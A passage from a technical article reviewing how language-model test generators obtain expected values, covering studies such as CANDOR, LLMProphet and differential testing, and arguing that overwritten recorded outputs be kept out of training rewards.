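| No Requirement Engineer | 88.2% | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote instead of the Curator | 89.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| One Panelist and no Curator | 82.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% |

Most of the panel's benefit came from having three opinions, which added 5 to 7 points even with a simple vote. The Curator added up to 2 more points. The Panelists clearly disagreed in over 70% of cases, so a single model's verdict would be a weak basis for changing a test.

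The researchers also made three mutants of each program. Accuracy hardly changed on this faulty code. For the medium LeetCode problems, for example, it was 91.1%. However, this figure includes inputs on which a mutant still behaves correctly, so it doesn't show how many mutants the tests would expose.

CANDOR also creates false failures, because 7% to 11% of its expected values were wrong on correct code. If 91% of values were right and errors were independent, ten tests would all be correct only 39% of the time. That would be a serious problem for an all-or-nothing training reward.

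The tool also needs a description, and the ones in these datasets were clear. It handles only methods that don't depend on a project's other classes or on external libraries, so the researchers left out Defects4J.

### Write the expected value without seeing the code

A pipeline can also withhold the code from the model from the start. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten real bugs from one Defects4J project, a library of Java utilities. For each bug, they compared the faulty and fixed code and wrote a plain-language requirement for the behaviour the fix introduced. They gave five models this requirement and basic details such as the method's name and input types. Each model wrote a small Java program to supply the expected results, which Ma and Eisty compared with their own hand-written oracle.

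DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the hand-written oracle on 88.9% of test cases on average. Mistral-7B did worst, at 66.2%. Results varied greatly between bugs. Every model was perfect on a time-zone lookup, but none did well on a rule that chooses a number type by counting decimal digits.

Four of the five models agreed more with the hand-written oracle than with the implementation, as we would want from a specification oracle, but only by 2 to 3 percentage points. Ma and Eisty don't specify whether the implementation was the faulty or the fixed version, so we can't tell from these differences how many bugs the models would have found.

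Ma and Eisty call their study a pilot, and its design probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. They wrote the requirements after seeing the fixes, so each one covers the behaviour that the original programmer got wrong. A requirement written before the bug was known might not mention that behaviour. They also cite AugmenTest, a tool that writes assertions from documentation and developers' comments. On 142 Java classes, at most 30% of its assertions were correct.

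A larger experiment gave much less encouraging results. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty Python programs written by five language models. For each model, they kept only the hardest bug per task, which fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger. Tests that a model wrote from the faulty code triggered about a third of these bugs but detected only 1% to 2%, mainly because the tests' expected values were wrong.

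The researchers then took the inputs that triggered a bug and had a model write new assertions for them, using the task description but not the code. Even with these inputs supplied, the corrected test suites detected at most 28.6% of the bugs, up from 1.0% with the original assertions. That result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%.

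These percentages count every bug, including those that no test in the suite triggered. With the same suites, the original tests triggered 32.3% of the bugs on average, so the new assertions caught roughly a quarter of the bugs they could have caught. That is still low, since correct expected values would have exposed all of them.

This may be consistent with CANDOR's 90%, which covers all expected values, most of them probably easy. Hamidi and colleagues selected inputs on which a language model had already made a mistake, and the model writing the test may misread the description in the same way.

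Detection improved only for test suites chosen by mutation score and did not change at all for those chosen by branch or statement coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged test inputs, but the result is still hard to explain because better assertions should help any suite that triggers a bug. We should therefore be cautious about the exact figures. Their conclusion that people still need to check the assertions also fits CANDOR's error rate.

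### Compare several implementations

If there is no usable description, the output can be checked against a second program. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and treats each difference as a possible bug. According to *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, JSONATG does this with two Java libraries for JSON, fastjson2 and fastjson, and people review the failures that occur only in fastjson2. This led to 59 bug reports, of which the developers had confirmed 47 and fixed 28. The method can therefore find real bugs, but the results don't measure how many bugs the two libraries share.

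Comparing the code's output with a second program's output misses errors that the two share. Suppose the code is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and the second program gives the same wrong output on five of them. The comparison misses those five errors and exposes the other five. If the second program is also wrong on five inputs that the code handles correctly, only half of the ten disagreements involve an error in the code.

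Mughal and Bilal rank references from most to least independent: a separately developed reference, a comparison among existing implementations, and agreement among programs that the same model wrote. Many projects have only the last option.

ConVerTest, another tool in the review, generates several programs and tests, runs every program against every test, and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It favours large groups that pass many tests, then uses a program from the best group to filter the tests. This raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points, with little loss of coverage. But if five of eight generated leap-year functions leave out the century rule, the faulty group could be chosen, which is also a risk with the majority votes used as training rewards.

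TrickCatcher generates variants of a program, ignores those whose output matches the original's, and takes the most common output among the rest as the expected value. If five of eight variants repeat the leap-year bug and three don't, the tool takes the expected value from those three and finds the bug. The same rule would raise a false alarm if the original function were right and only one variant were wrong. TrickCatcher's output is therefore better used to start a review than to overwrite a test.

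Metamorphic relations don't require a second program. They compare the results of related runs, so a tester can use them without knowing the right answer for each input. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so `is_leap_year(year)` should equal `is_leap_year(year + 400)`. The faulty function passes this check because 1900 and 2300 both divide by 4. A stronger check counts the leap years in any 400 consecutive years:

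```python
def test_leap_years_in_400_years():
    assert sum(is_leap_year(y) for y in range(1900, 2300)) == 97
```

The faulty function returns 100 instead of the expected 97, so the test fails. No tool could get 97 by recording the function's output. But the test doesn't show which years are wrong, and somebody had to know the calendar rule to write it.

### Look for recorded values that seem wrong

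Many existing test files contain only recorded outputs, with no original expectation to restore. *From Implemented to Expected Behaviors* (Ruberto, Perera and colleagues, 2025) proposes LLMProphet for these files. It prompts a model to judge, one recorded test at a time, whether the test's assertion would hold on a correct implementation. The prompt includes the names and input types of the methods, and the other recorded tests as examples, but not the code. It also includes a warning that some of the examples may be wrong.

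One example is a flight-booking program. A customer wants to fly on 20 May and can move the date by up to four days, but the recorded test expects a flight on 15 May, one day too early. All five models tested recognised the error.

Ruberto and colleagues then varied the number of examples and how many of them were wrong. GPT-4o judged both the faulty assertion and a correct one in ten settings, and 19 of its 20 answers were right. Its one mistake was rejecting the correct assertion when all five examples were faulty. With ten faulty examples, it judged both assertions correctly.

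All 20 answers concern the same method, so the experiment doesn't show how often LLMProphet would be right on other software. GPT-4o was also right when it saw no examples, so the recorded tests made no measurable difference here. The method's name and the word `flexibilityDays` were enough for it to answer correctly, but method names may give no such clue to a company's private discount rule.

The model also checks only whether a value is plausible. If the program should have offered 18 May but returned 19 May, the recorded date would still be within the customer's range, and LLMProphet would probably accept it. Ruberto and colleagues had not yet built a complete tool or tested it widely. For now, LLMProphet's results could help a reviewer decide which recorded values to check first.

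### Evaluate generators on faulty and fixed code

A tool's developers can't see whether any of these remedies works if they measure only pass rates, coverage and mutation scores.

*Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, by Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, shows how this can affect a careful study. The researchers collected 13,866 assertions that developers had added to 135 Java projects from September 2024 onward, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models received each test up to the missing assertion, along with the code of the methods the test called. The models' assertions reached an average mutation score of 43%, compared with 45% for the developers' own.

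Before calculating the score, the researchers removed every generated assertion that failed on the current code, including any that had exposed an existing bug. The 43% is therefore evidence that the assertions can detect later changes, but it provides little information about whether they can detect bugs already in the code.

Researchers evaluating existing bugs should take tests written from the faulty version of a program and run all of them, including those that fail, on both the faulty and fixed versions. Charoosaei and colleagues did this with injected faults, and Zhao and colleagues with real ones. Researchers should first run their reference tests on the fixed version to exclude failures with unrelated causes, such as a changed dependency.

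The share of fault-enforcing tests isn't enough by itself, because a tool could reduce it to zero by producing no tests. The results should also include how many bugs the tests reveal and how many tests are invalid.

A software team could probably run such an evaluation on its own history, using the version of the code from before each bug fix. This would show how often the team's chosen tool preserves the kinds of bugs its programmers make. It wouldn't find bugs in the current code, because no fixed version exists yet.

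### Keep most recorded outputs out of the reward

For training, the safest rule is to leave overwritten tests out of the reward unless the task is to preserve existing behaviour, as in refactoring. For other tasks, each expected value should come from a description or a trusted reference solution.

This rule is an inference from examples such as the eight leap-year candidates, where the overwritten test for 1900 penalised the correct functions. Having no test for 1900 would have done less harm, because the model would just have learned nothing from the group.

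Two studies together give the rule some indirect support. Training with weak tests did little measurable harm in Zhang's experiment, but Zhu and Kang found clear losses when they trained on a model's own wrong answers. The studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Leaving tests out discards correct overwritten values along with the wrong ones. A pipeline that stores both the original and observed values can later restore any that a reviewer or a specification confirms. If it kept only the observed output, it can't identify which tests to review.
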